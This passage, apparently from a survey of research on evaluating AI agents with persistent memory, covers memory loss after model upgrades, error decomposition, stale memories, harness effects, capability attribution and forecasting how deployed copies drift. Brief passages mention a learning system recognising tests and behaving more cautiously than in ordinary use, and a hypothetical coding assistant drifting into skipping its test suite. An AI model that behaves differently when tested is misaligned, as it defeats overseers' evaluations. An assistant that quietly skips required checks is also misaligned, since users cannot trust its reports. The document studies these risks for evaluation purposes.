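| Rewritten summary | −3 points | +24 points | −5 points | +22 points |
| Consolidating | +7 points | −1 point | −4 points | +64 points |

As expected, GPT-6-luna kept facts in the notebook that GPT-4o-mini would have deleted, and GPT-4o-mini deleted facts that GPT-6-luna would have kept. With 18 histories for each GPT figure, the 95% margins are roughly 14 and 12 points, so both effects are probably real. The summary's 24-point loss has a margin of about 23 points, so that result is much less certain.

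When the newer Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the loss rose by 64 points (last column). On its own, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. An upgrade can therefore damage the memory already stored for a user, even if the new model is better at most other tasks.

Switching models in the opposite direction could not undo the damage, because many facts had probably already been lost when Haiku 4.5 took over at session 30, and the user never repeated them. A provider that wants to be able to reverse an upgrade needs to keep a copy of the store from before the upgrade.

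Scores for the raw archive and the stores that extract facts changed by no more than 3 points after any replacement. A new model might still record later facts badly. The measure would not detect this, because it checks only whether the store still holds the early facts, all of which the user stated in the first eight sessions, long before the replacement. A real upgrade would usually also change the model that answers questions, which this experiment deliberately keeps the same.

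### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer may come from a fact that the system never stored, a search that did not find it, or a model that had the fact and misused it. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues repeat each question under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally.
2. Ideal retrieval returns every item in the agent's own store that contains the right value or a competing one.
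3. Ideal context supplies the original exchanges that contain those values, so the agent depends on neither its own search nor its own notes.

If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under these conditions, then

read error = A₂ − A₁, write error = A₃ − A₂, use error = 1 − A₃.

In an invented example, accuracy is 0.55 normally, 0.80 with ideal retrieval and 0.95 with ideal context. The read error is then 0.25, the write error 0.15 and the use error 0.05, which add up to the agent's total error of 0.45. The developer should probably improve retrieval first.

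These figures can guide repairs, but they don't fully explain what causes the errors, because the split depends on the order in which the parts are replaced. Suppose the developer of the invented system first perfected the notes and kept the old search. Accuracy might rise only from 0.55 to 0.60, because the search would still miss most of the better notes. Fixing the search afterwards would raise accuracy to 0.95. Measured in this order, the same system has a write error of 0.05 and a read error of 0.35.

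The measured use error is also lower than it would be in real conditions, because the model gets clean evidence. For Mem0, a system that extracts facts and decides whether to add, update or delete them, the use error at session 50 was 2% with clean evidence and 20% when the researchers mixed the same evidence into the agent's search results.

The comparison is still useful for telling search errors from storage errors. In one example, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank and another person's app works with StarlingBank. When Zhu and colleagues asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly with ideal retrieval, so better search would have fixed their error. The other three answered correctly only when given the original exchanges. Mem0, for example, had stored that "it" worked with StarlingBank without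 recording what "it" was, so no search could have fixed the error.

When the whole memory goes into the prompt, there is no search step to replace, so the researchers check whether the right value is still in the text. They count a missing value as a write error and one that is present but unused as a read error.

### Why direct questions understate failures

Zhu and colleagues posed their questions both directly and as tasks. A direct question, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?", specifies the fact to look for. A user is more likely to ask for an email to the nutritionist about next month's meals, and the agent has to realise that it needs a name. Accuracy was lower with tasks across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. The model could answer the tasks when it had the evidence, so the wording alone does not explain most of the gap.

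Systems that search their memory failed mostly because a vague request led to a poor search. Systems with the whole memory in the prompt more often failed to use the name when writing, even though it was in the prompt. Most of the failed emails still looked complete but had a placeholder, no name or the wrong person's name. Only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for help.

*DolphinBench* (2026) tests memory only through actions. For example, a tester tells the agent to post an update in the team's channel rather than asking which messaging platform the team uses. The benchmark includes a task only if an agent succeeds with the relevant history and fails without it, which excludes tasks that an agent could complete by guessing. The best agent completed 70.67% of the tasks.

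An agent can retrieve the right fact and still not use it. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved the correct latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A test of retrieval alone would have counted all 55 as successes. *MemAudit* (2026) found that long-term memory failures may not show up in immediate task success, since an agent can finish its current task without saving information it will need later. Testers should therefore check the agent's stored memory as well as its finished work.

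### Relying too much on old context

An assistant can also fail by finding and using a note that is wrong because the project has changed, as with the local server in the coding assistant's notes. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such changes in 161 service tasks, like making reservations and placing orders, each spread over several sessions. Five models acted as the assistant, and one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also played the user in every run.

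To pass a task, an agent had to leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory reply and call the right tools in the right order. Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall, passed 78% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 48% in all three. In about 30% of the tasks, the same model with the same history passed some runs and failed others.

Most failures involved missing tool calls, and most of the ten tools that agents most often failed to call look up or verify information, such as a user's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents treat their history as a reliable account of the user's present situation. This is plausible, but their results do not include the same tasks without a history, so the agents might have skipped the checks anyway. A tester could settle this by running the final session with and without the earlier ones. If, for example, agents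 checked the membership in 90% of runs without the history and 60% with it, the history would be the likely cause.

Requiring every check is also strict. An agent may reasonably skip a second membership lookup if the first was an hour ago, but not if it was six months ago. A fair test would vary the age of the information and how serious an error would be.

### When memory is worse than none

To find out whether memory helps at all, a tester needs a version of the agent without it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) defines the net effect as

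Δ = accuracy with memory − accuracy without memory,

and measures it when the memory holds the correct value, an outdated value, or both. It separately records how often the agent acts on the outdated value. An agent can rely on old information often and still come out ahead if its memory is usually right.

Outdated memory can greatly reduce an agent's performance. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that process both images and text as they moved through simulated environments using a remembered map. In one setting, a GPT-4o agent that trusted outdated memories succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Removing outdated entries, using perfect information about which were outdated, made the success rate 18 to 24 percentage points higher than when they were left in. The harm therefore came more from trusting entries without checking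 them than from changes in the environment.

Old entries can also mislead a model when the current value is in the store. *TASK Memory* (2026) added 100 memories to a store and then revised 50. With ordinary keyword search and no links marking which entries had been replaced, Qwen3-8B gave the old value for 53.3% of the revised facts and Llama 3.1 8B for 14.0%. Since both used the same kind of search, much of the difference probably comes from how the models choose between conflicting entries. Adding these links automatically greatly reduced the problem. But a cruder method, which replaced any entry about the same subject, wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a store where many entries shared a subject.

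The same difficulty appears in *StaleBench* (2026). When the model GLM-4.6 could edit and delete old entries, a reader answered 98.0% of the questions correctly. Accuracy dropped to 81.3% when new information used a short form of a name, because the search did not find the older entry under the full name and so the model could not delete it. For the coding assistant, a note that "the server is gone" may leave an entry about "the local PostgreSQL instance" unchanged.

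General memory benchmarks can entirely miss a system's weakness in handling outdated memories. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) compared five memory systems on several tests. Mem0 scored 56.7% on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, while CUPMem scored 50.8%. On STALE, which tests outdated memories, Mem0 scored 6.2% and CUPMem 51.7%. A change can also make related memories outdated. If a project drops its database server, the notes on starting it, backing it up and logging in to it are all out of date, even though nobody has contradicted them individually.

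Timing can cause outdated answers too. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Memory* that some systems take longer to process a session than the user takes to start the next one. The system must then either make the user wait or answer from the old memory. A tester who always waits for the update to finish will not see this failure.

The memory software may change during a long test. *StaleBench* warns that a new minor release can drop a mechanism from the default settings without changing the documented interface, so testers should pin the memory software's version as well as the model's.

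### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Agents can also store general lessons from their experience, such as a strategy for a type of puzzle. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to ARC-AGI visual puzzles and had it repeatedly consolidate them into written lessons. The model then failed 54% of the puzzles it had solved without memory. Bad source material cannot explain this, because the solutions were correct and the same material produced different memories when the model consolidated it on a different schedule.

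Some of the 54% may be regression to the mean, because the model had probably solved a few of those problems by luck. If it failed 10% of them in a second run without memory, the memory would account for about 44 points. Regression to the mean does not affect the second finding, which is that an agent limited to keeping or deleting raw records, without turning them into general lessons, did at least as well as every consolidating method Zhang tested.

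Simple records also did better in other work. A survey by Ding and colleagues cites a benchmark in which putting recent history directly into the context worked better than several purpose-built memory systems. *AMBER* (2026) found a similar advantage within single web tasks. After the environment rejected an invalid action, agents that only added to their memory repeated the action 1.29 times on average, compared with 1.95 times for agents that overwrote their memory. The error message was still in memory at the third step in only 7.5% of the overwriting agents' runs.

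Even with these results, an agent may have reason to delete some information. In AgingBench's raw archive, old values pile up over 50 sessions. A safer design keeps the original records, marks which facts are current, and lets the agent go back to them when a summary is unclear.

Checking lessons before storing them may not be enough either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 vetted each new skill before an agent could store it for use on a simulated shopping site. The vetted skills improved one agent design's performance but worsened another's, so a tester has to measure the skills' effect in the system that will use them.

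### When experience improves performance

AgingBench detects losses well but improvement poorly, because its early facts are often easy to recall at session 8 and nothing in the later sessions makes them easier to recall. To measure learning, a test needs later tasks in which earlier experience is useful.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) introduced MemoryArena, in which an agent acts in an environment over several sessions and the later parts of a task depend on the earlier ones. The paper argues that this structure is necessary because memory systems have nearly reached the maximum score on some recall tests, while it remains unclear whether those systems make agents better at their work.

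The most direct evidence of improvement comes from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), which tested 20 models in 18 environments, with streams of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. Average scores rose as the agents gained experience and stayed low when they had none. In the 24-task streams, however, scores fell at tasks 9 and 17. The environments changed over time, which can make earlier experience outdated. GPT-5.4's stored experience covered a growing share of each environment's structure, but its task scores stayed far below those of the other models shown.

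A memory can also stay accurate over many sessions without keeping a growing pile of text. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, convert each session into a fixed-size array of numbers, q(t), and blend it into the accumulated memory, h(t):

h(t) = z(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) × q(t).

Each element of z(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old memory to keep. A trained component sets these values for each session. If they were all fixed at 0.9 instead, only 12% of a session's contribution would remain after 20 updates. After 60 updates, the memory retained 6.6 times as much of the contribution from sessions that introduced a new topic as from sessions that added detail to an existing one. The system then turns h(t) into small adjustments to the model's weights, so the prompt doesn't need to include old text.

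On PERMA, a test of users' changing preferences, RPMem scored 85.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 72.5% when the same model read the full history. Accuracy was 86.7% just after the relevant event and 86.5% after further sessions, which shows good retention but not improvement with experience. Zhao and colleagues also trained the blending component on other PERMA users, an advantage the text-based memories lacked. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data scored 25 points lower, so the extra data alone does not explain the result.

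Storing memory in the weights made the model worse at other tasks. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.7% to 77.9%, and scores in general knowledge and mathematics fell by less. A tester who measured only memory would have missed these changes. The memory still worked when the model was switched partway through a history. Accuracy was 85.4% after a switch from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B and 76.0% after the reverse switch, compared with 91.2% for Qwen3-8B in the same setting with no switch.

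Improvement can also mean working faster rather than better. When the research agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* kept their state between tasks, they were faster mostly because they found a first valid solution earlier, and sometimes because that solution was better. After the researchers controlled for both factors, no agent kept an advantage. The agents had learned how to begin, but showed no sign of getting better at improving a solution. A faster start is still useful to a developer who pays for every hour of work.

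A rising score is not enough to show that experience helped, because later tasks may be easier. Suppose the coding assistant's success rate rises from 60% in week 1 to 75% in week 4, while a copy that starts each job with an empty store rises from 60% to 72%. Experience then accounts for about 3 of the 15 points. *PAST-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by running the same agent with its stored state switched on and off.

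It also records what the agent saves and opens, which can explain why earlier sessions didn't help. In one case, an agent had two sessions to learn how to migrate a database. It listed its existing skills both times but never saved a new one, so it had nothing to reuse in the later sessions. When the researchers removed one component of the harness, the agent saved the skill in the first session and opened it in both later tests.

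## Attributing a capability to a system whose state changes

Two developers install the same coding assistant on the same day. A month later, one copy can migrate a database without help and the other can't, because only the first copy saved useful notes from an earlier migration. Someone who asks whether the assistant can migrate databases might mean the model inside both copies, the product both developers bought, or one particular copy. A test result for one of these may not hold for the others.

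### The inference from a snapshot

People who rely on a score from a fresh system are making an argument with two premises:

1. The test measured how the system performs in its initial state.
2. In use, the system performs as it does in that state.
3. Therefore, the system in use has the measured capability.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government safety institute depends on the second premise. The institute tests a model and reports on its risks before the developer releases it. The report describes the released model only if that model stays the same as the one the institute tested.

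For a system that learns or keeps notes, the second premise can fail in several ways. The tested state may be gone by the second session. Copies that start out identical collect different notes, so they soon stop sharing a single state. A system might also learn to recognise tests, for example from their formal wording, and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. Even a test on day 30 would then give a wrong picture of how the system ordinarily behaves that day.

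When the second premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. An assistant with a month of notes may repair as many bugs as a fresh one. To restore the argument, a tester needs a premise that evidence can support, such as "after 30 sessions of ordinary use, at least 90% of copies score within five points of a fresh copy". That premise describes a product across the many histories its copies may have. A claim about the model alone, or about one copy, needs different evidence.

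### The frozen model

Harding and Sharadin (2024) make the best case for attributing capabilities to the model itself, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of choosing each word and the software around the model. They compare this to a person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and who still has that ability even if they perform poorly in a badly lit room.

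On their account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model "tries", in their thin sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. A tester can check this by altering the input. The output should change if the alteration matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. For example, a model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right. But it will still answer 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding.

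The assistant's notes are background conditions too. If a bad note leads the assistant to skip the slow tests, the model can still run them, and the assistant will run them again once the note is deleted. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which a perfect content filter blocks a model's harmful outputs. They conclude that the model keeps its generic ability to produce those outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment, because the filter masks it.

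On this account, the snapshot inference is valid when the model succeeds. If a fresh model reliably repairs a certain kind of bug, then suitable conditions exist, and no later note can change that while the weights stay the same. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might succeed in conditions that nobody tried, such as with a store full of relevant notes. This matters most for dangerous abilities. A safety test with an empty store can establish that a model has one, but a clean result doesn't rule out that the model would show it after 50 sessions.

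Requiring the model to try keeps evaluators from inferring too much capability from a success that relied on helpful stored notes. Suppose the assistant's notes contain a finished patch for a bug. If the tester changes the bug and the assistant submits the same patch, it was copying the patch rather than repairing the bug.

The main weakness of this view is that it is of little use to the user. A developer whose assistant skips the test suite in 60% of jobs gains nothing from knowing that the model could run it. The view also fits poorly with systems whose weights change. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so a system that updated its weights after every conversation would become a new model each time, and a capability could not be attributed to any one model over time.

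### The model with its harness and store

Harding and Sharadin also say that it makes sense to treat surrounding software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. The developer can't alter most of the coding assistant's harness, so by this principle the harness belongs to what is being tested. So do the rules for saving and loading notes, but not the notes themselves, which differ from copy to copy.

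*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice among models of similar strength. A model receives only the text that the harness puts in its context, so recovery from errors and coherence over a long job depend on the harness as well as the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% with that harness and 55.4% with a different one, Claude Code.

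*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found the reverse across a collection of agent benchmarks, where the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Both results can be correct, because the model or the harness will look more important when the sample includes both weak and strong examples of it.

The answer also depends on how researchers count the interaction, which is the extent to which a harness suits some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues count it toward the harness, as does *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, in its "harness share". Suppose models account for 30% of the variation in scores, harnesses for 25% and the interaction for 45%. Counting the interaction toward the harness gives the harness 70%, while counting it toward the model gives the model 75%. A large interaction is therefore a reason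 to attribute the capability to the model and harness together.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports an experiment in which a good score required both a capable player and a good harness. Models built their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and revised them twice after playing five of the games. The models' weights never changed. Each version then played 20 other games, and its score reflected how many levels it completed and how efficiently it did so compared with people. When the researchers swapped harnesses between models, those built by GPT-5.6 Sol did not raise the scores of two other models, Terra and Luna. Scores with harnesses built by Sonnet stayed near zero even when Sol was the player.

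The 27 harnesses also developed very differently. A single revision raised one harness's score from 29.24 to 53.56, while revisions to another lowered its score from 43.95 to 21.99. Ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 3.99. If the other harnesses varied as much, two evaluations of the same unchanged harness would differ by more than about 11 points only one time in 20, so both changes are probably real. The average change across the 27 over both revisions was a gain of 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average alone would not show these large changes in individual harnesses.

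### One instance with its history

A developer works with one copy of the assistant, and that copy's next patch depends on its own notes. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for this by defining performance as the expected score on a task for an agent with a particular history. In a preliminary study, they gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders. Clin, an agent that stores general rules about cause and effect, had the best average score in one order and the worst in the other. They ran each order only three times, so chance may explain some of the change.

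Their main experiment was larger, with 50 task sequences per condition, each run five times. All eight agents used the same model, so they differed only in how they stored and used experience. To find out which tasks help with which others, the researchers had three models attempt each task with another task as a worked example. They then built histories from mostly helpful or mostly harmful tasks and repeated one test task throughout.

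On code generation, all eight agents scored lower after harmful histories than after a short warm-up, by 0.80 to 14.28 points. Five also scored below their warm-up level after mostly helpful histories. But seven of the eight recovered when a block of helpful tasks followed a block of harmful ones, so recent tasks may affect an agent's performance more than older ones do.

The benchmark's forgetting score averages every shortfall from the warm-up level and counts any gain as zero, so it can be positive even when an agent has forgotten nothing. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of passing the test task, and a tester scores one attempt after the warm-up and one later. The agent will pass the first and fail the second in a quarter of cases, giving an average forgetting score of 25 points.

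Before crediting a copy with a new capability, a tester also has to show that the copy's history produced it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures gain for this purpose. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also requires the improvement to survive delay and interference, carry over to new tasks and remain open to revision.

People who form a relationship with an AI system may care only about the capabilities of their individual copy. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that users judge whether a changed robot is still the same agent by how they recognise it, how it usually behaves and what they have shared with it. The paper offers a theory without experimental results. Because a robot can seem like the same companion after losing an ability, users' judgements of its identity also don't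 show whether it has kept its capabilities.

Claims made under this view generalize poorly. A test of one developer's copy on day 30 is weak evidence about a colleague's copy, and it may be out of date by day 40. Someone choosing a product needs to know how the model, harness and store perform across many histories, but someone deciding whether to trust an existing copy with tonight's migration should test that copy.

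### Two systems over four histories

Suppose a tester puts systems A and B through the same four scripted histories of 30 sessions, then gives them the same test.

| History | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 74 |
| 3 | 58 | 76 |
| 4 | 84 | 75 |
| Mean | 76 | 75 |
| Lowest | 58 | 74 |

A has the higher mean. If the four histories are typical of real use, the means estimate what a company would get on average from thousands of copies. But with so few histories, the 95% interval for A's one-point lead runs from about −19 to 21, so the test doesn't establish which system is better on average. It would also be misleading to say A performs at a level of 76, because no copy of A scored close to that.

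B has the higher minimum, and none of these four histories took it below 74. This doesn't show that B is safe from a collapse. Even if 53% of all possible histories took B below 74, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none among four. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence, the tester would need 59 histories with no score below 74.

A third summary is the share of histories in which a system reaches the standard the user needs. If the standard is 70, A reaches it in three histories out of four and B in all four. If it is 80, A still reaches it in three, but B in none. Because the choice of standard can change which system does better, the user should set it before seeing the scores.

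The choice also depends on what the user can do about a bad copy. A developer who will keep one copy for a year, and might not notice a decline, has reason to prefer B. A company that tests its copies every week and resets the bad ones may do better with A, whose other three scores average 82.

### Where the variation comes from

A tester can divide the variation in these eight scores into parts. The total variation is the sum of each score's squared distance from the overall mean of 75.5.

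| Source | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| System | 2 | Under 1% |
| History | 199 | 45% |
| Interaction of system and history, plus chance | 243 | 55% |

Knowing which system produced a score barely helps predict it. The largest part of the variation in scores comes from the third history, which lowered A's score but not B's, unless A's low score was due to chance.

Items add further sources of variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses generalizability theory, a method from psychology, to divide scores among systems, items, judges and repeated runs. With histories in place of judges, the score of system s after history h on item i in run r is

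X = μ + S + H + I + SH + SI + HI + SHI + R.

Here μ is the overall mean. S, H and I are the separate effects of the system, the history and the item, and R is chance variation between runs. The combined terms are interactions, so SH is large when, for example, a particular history helps one system and harms another. Only S supports a general statement that one system is better. With one run of each combination, a tester can't separate R from the interaction of all three factors, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs of each.

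A tester can repeat a run of a system with memory either by testing copies of its saved state or by replaying its history. Suppose ten copies of A, taken at the end of history 3, all score about 58. The low score then reflects A's state rather than luck in the test. But if the tester replays history 3 from the beginning and A usually scores 80, the history itself does not explain the low score. A chance event along the way, such as one badly worded note, probably caused the loss. The tester could then use the repeated questions from AgingBench to identify whether the fault lies in storing, finding or using that note.

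Adding items or test runs can't make up for having too few histories. Suppose A's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points between histories and 4 points between test runs of the same history. With four histories and ten test runs each, the standard error of A's mean is √(144/4 + 16/40), or 6.0 points. With 40 histories and one run each, it is √(160/40), or 2.0 points. Both designs use 40 tests, although the extra histories take more resources to produce.

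In one test, task order affected a memory agent's results more than random sampling of the model's output did. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tested the agent on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and reported a variability of 1.8 from task order and 1.1 from sampling. If these are independent standard deviations, order accounts for 73% of their combined variance. Many tests don't allow this comparison. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, notes that none of the three earlier benchmarks it examined repeats training with another random seed. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of order from ordinary variation in training.

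### Sampling histories and forecasting change

To evaluate systems that learn, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sampling many histories before release and forecasting each copy's development afterwards. They have not built the test environment or trained the forecasting software, and their position paper contains no results of their own.

Before release, a tester would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories in a controlled environment. The inputs could come from a script, from simulated users, or from the system's own choices. Scripts allow exact comparisons, while simulated users are more realistic because their requests depend on the system's behaviour. At regular intervals, the tester would pause learning and measure each copy's capabilities and propensities. Over many histories, these measurements would show which behavioural profiles the system can reach and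 how often it reaches them.

Pausing learning keeps the test from becoming part of the system's experience, but it can interfere with the system. A coding assistant may write a task list to its store halfway through a job. If the tester makes the store read-only, the assistant may fail a job it could normally do. Testing a disposable copy with learning switched on avoids this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system might also recognise the simulation and behave strategically.

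The recorded histories would then be used to train a monitor. Each training example would pair a system's state and its next inputs with the profile the tester later measured. After release, the monitor might forecast a 20% chance that a developer's assistant will be skipping most of its tests by session 30. The closest existing work that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. The statistical model does not cover memory that lasts across sessions.

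A monitor's forecasts should at least be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the copies with a 20% forecast go on to develop the problem. But if 5% of all copies develop the problem, a monitor that gives every copy a 5% forecast is perfectly calibrated, and the developer still can't use it to decide which copies to reset. A useful monitor must also give higher forecasts to the copies that develop the problem than to the rest, and must do so on histories that were not in its training data.

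### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if small differences between two systems usually stay small. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because tiny differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system. This limits weather forecasts, even though scientists understand the equations well.

If the difference between two copies starts at d and grows at a rate λ per session, it is d × e^(λn) after n sessions. Here, the forecast is useless once the difference reaches 1, which happens after about ln(1/d)/λ sessions. The rate λ is called a Lyapunov exponent.

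Suppose the difference doubles every session, so that λ is about 0.69. If the tester can measure the starting state to within one part in a thousand, the forecast lasts for 10 sessions. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 10 more sessions. A forecast for session 30 would need a precision of about one part in a billion.

Nobody knows whether deployed assistants behave like this. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists measuring this exponent for text generation as an open problem. *Chaos in reason* (2026) made tiny changes to the internal state of models as they reasoned step by step. The altered and unaltered runs produced identical words at first, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Once a single word differed, the runs quickly separated. Because words change in jumps rather than continuously,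 the experiment could not produce a reliable overall exponent.

Forecasts of a system can be unreliable even when it has no positive Lyapunov exponent. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the standard exponent averages the growth of infinitely small differences over infinite time. A system can therefore react sharply to one ordinary change, such as a new note, even if that average shows no growth. Testers can learn more by running two groups of copies of the system, with stores that differ by one note, and measuring how far apart the groups' profiles are after 10 and 30 sessions.

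Pacchiardi and colleagues say that one diverging pair of histories is enough to demonstrate chaos. That is true of a system without randomness, but two identical copies of a language model can also diverge by chance, so the tester needs a third group whose store is identical to the first group's. The tester can attribute divergence to the changed note only if the group with that note diverges from the first group more than the third group does.

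Different outputs don't necessarily mean different capabilities. Two copies of the assistant may write completely different code, yet each may still repair 75% of bugs and run the tests every time. Similarly, nobody can predict London's weather on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A monitor might forecast an assistant's success rate well even if it can't forecast what the assistant will write.

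### More than one stable end state

The other obstacle arises in sampling histories, because a system may have several attractors, which are stable conditions it tends to settle into from different starting points. If every simulated history starts near one attractor, the tester will never see the others.

Suppose the assistant keeps notes on how it usually finishes a job and tends to follow them. Let x be the share of jobs in which it runs the full test suite, and let x change each week to 3x² − 2x³. A copy that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and then 3%. Whether the habit grows or dies out depends on whether the copy starts above or below 50%. A tester whose copies all started at 60% or more would wrongly conclude that the assistant always becomes more careful.

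This system is easy to forecast except near 50%, so a system can have multiple end states without being chaotic. A system can also be chaotic with only one attractor, or chaotic with several. A tester checks for chaos by comparing nearly identical copies of the system, and for other end states by running it from very different starting conditions.

Rare end states are hard to find even with a fair sample of histories. If 1% of histories end in a bad state, a tester who runs 100 histories has a 37% chance of missing it. The tester would need 299 histories for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At the same rate, a product with 10,000 users would have about 100 copies in a bad state. Attackers make the problem worse because they can search for inputs that push a system into a bad state, and the system may stay there after the attack ends.

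### Objections to the proposal

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They accept that this may be true but say only experiments on existing systems can settle it. They suggest designs that might reduce the problem, such as limiting how much a system can learn before its next test, or pausing and reversing its learning when a monitor's confidence drops.

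They also suggest a contractive update rule, which makes the differences between copies shrink. They don't discuss a drawback of this rule, which is that it also shrinks differences that came from useful experience. If every difference halves each session, only about a thousandth of it remains after ten sessions. Such a system would be predictable partly because it forgets. A designer could apply the rule to habits that should stay the same, such as running the tests, and exempt project facts.

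A second objection is that existing output filters are enough. "Longitudinal Evaluation of Higher-Order Capability and Cohesion in AI Systems" argues that filters will still block clearly harmful text but may miss new capabilities or catch them too late. The coding assistant example supports this, because an assistant that has stopped running its tests produces no forbidden text for a filter to block.

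Critics might also say that developers already explore a model's possible behaviour by fine-tuning it and attacking it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar but argue that these tests ignore what happens to a particular system in use. Their reply is weaker for sampling histories, which extends existing methods to longer periods, than for forecasting how an individual copy will change, which is more distinct from those methods.

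Others might object that users build so many kinds of agent from one model that nobody can test them all in advance. The paper presents this as a further reason to study how agents develop. But the variety also limits the paper's method, because histories sampled with one harness may not represent those produced with another.

The last objection is that researchers already know how to test systems that learn, by running a full set of tests after every learning step. The reply is that this works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general assistant that learns separately from each user. With 10,000 users and one learning step a day, a 500-item test after every step would require 5 million answers a day. Testing a random sample of 60 copies each week would require only 30,000 answers a week. This would estimate how the product performs across its users, but leave almost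 every individual copy untested.

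## Comparing systems that have different histories

To compare two coding assistants after a month of use, a tester has to give each a month's history. With replay, the tester records one history and feeds it to both assistants, and each writes its own notes as it reads. Both get the same input, but the record may include questions and edits that neither would have made. Alternatively, the tester can let each assistant act for itself, so that its notes come from its own work. But by the second week the two assistants are working on different code, and a difference in their scores may come from the code rather than the assistants.

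### Replayed and self-generated histories

*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tested the same memory systems on conversations they had taken part in and on replayed ones. A language model played users whose circumstances changed from one period to the next, and after each period the assistants answered multiple-choice questions about what would suit the user now. In the self-generated condition, scripted messages introduced the same facts to every assistant, but the rest of each conversation depended on the assistant's replies. In the replay condition, every assistant read conversations GPT-4.1 had held. The memory score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an assistant with perfect information about the user.

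The best of ten memory setups scored 0.291 with self-generated histories. It looked up 30 stored items for each answer, and an otherwise identical setup that looked up 10 scored 0.275. Under replay, the 30-item setup scored 0.253 and fell to fourth, while the 10-item setup scored 0.273 and came first. A developer who tuned the system on replayed conversations would therefore have picked the setting that did worse in the system's own conversations. Both gaps are about 0.02 and come from only 20 simulated users, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank. Rankings of eight language models without added memory changed less, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from third to fifth under replay.

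Replay can also favour one kind of memory over another. In *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents played text adventure games and then answered questions about either their own game or a single game that GPT-4.1 had played. GPT-5.1 with the whole log in its context did better on GPT-4.1's game than on its own games, but with either of two memory systems, LangMem or A-MEM, it tended to do better on its own.

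Agents that play different games can't get identical questions. Li and colleagues generate all questions from the same templates, keep the mix of question types balanced, and can restrict the questions to the first 50 steps. These controls don't equalise how much happens to each agent, so one that spends 50 steps in one room has less to remember than one that explores ten.

Replay can test decisions as well as recall. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a set of psychological tasks, the software prompts the agent for its next action, scores the agent's choice, and then continues with the recorded action regardless. In other runs, it continues with the agent's own choices. *MemoryBench* (2025) also includes both designs.

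Testers can replay the same history to every system to estimate how well each one stores and uses a given experience, which is why HSC-Bench gave all its receiving models the same unfinished work. They can also let each system generate its own history to estimate how well it does after that experience, which is closer to what a user gets. To combine the two methods, a tester can have each of two assistants produce a history and then replay it to the other. The scores below are invented.

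| | After A's history | After B's history |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 70 |
| Assistant B | 74 | 68 |

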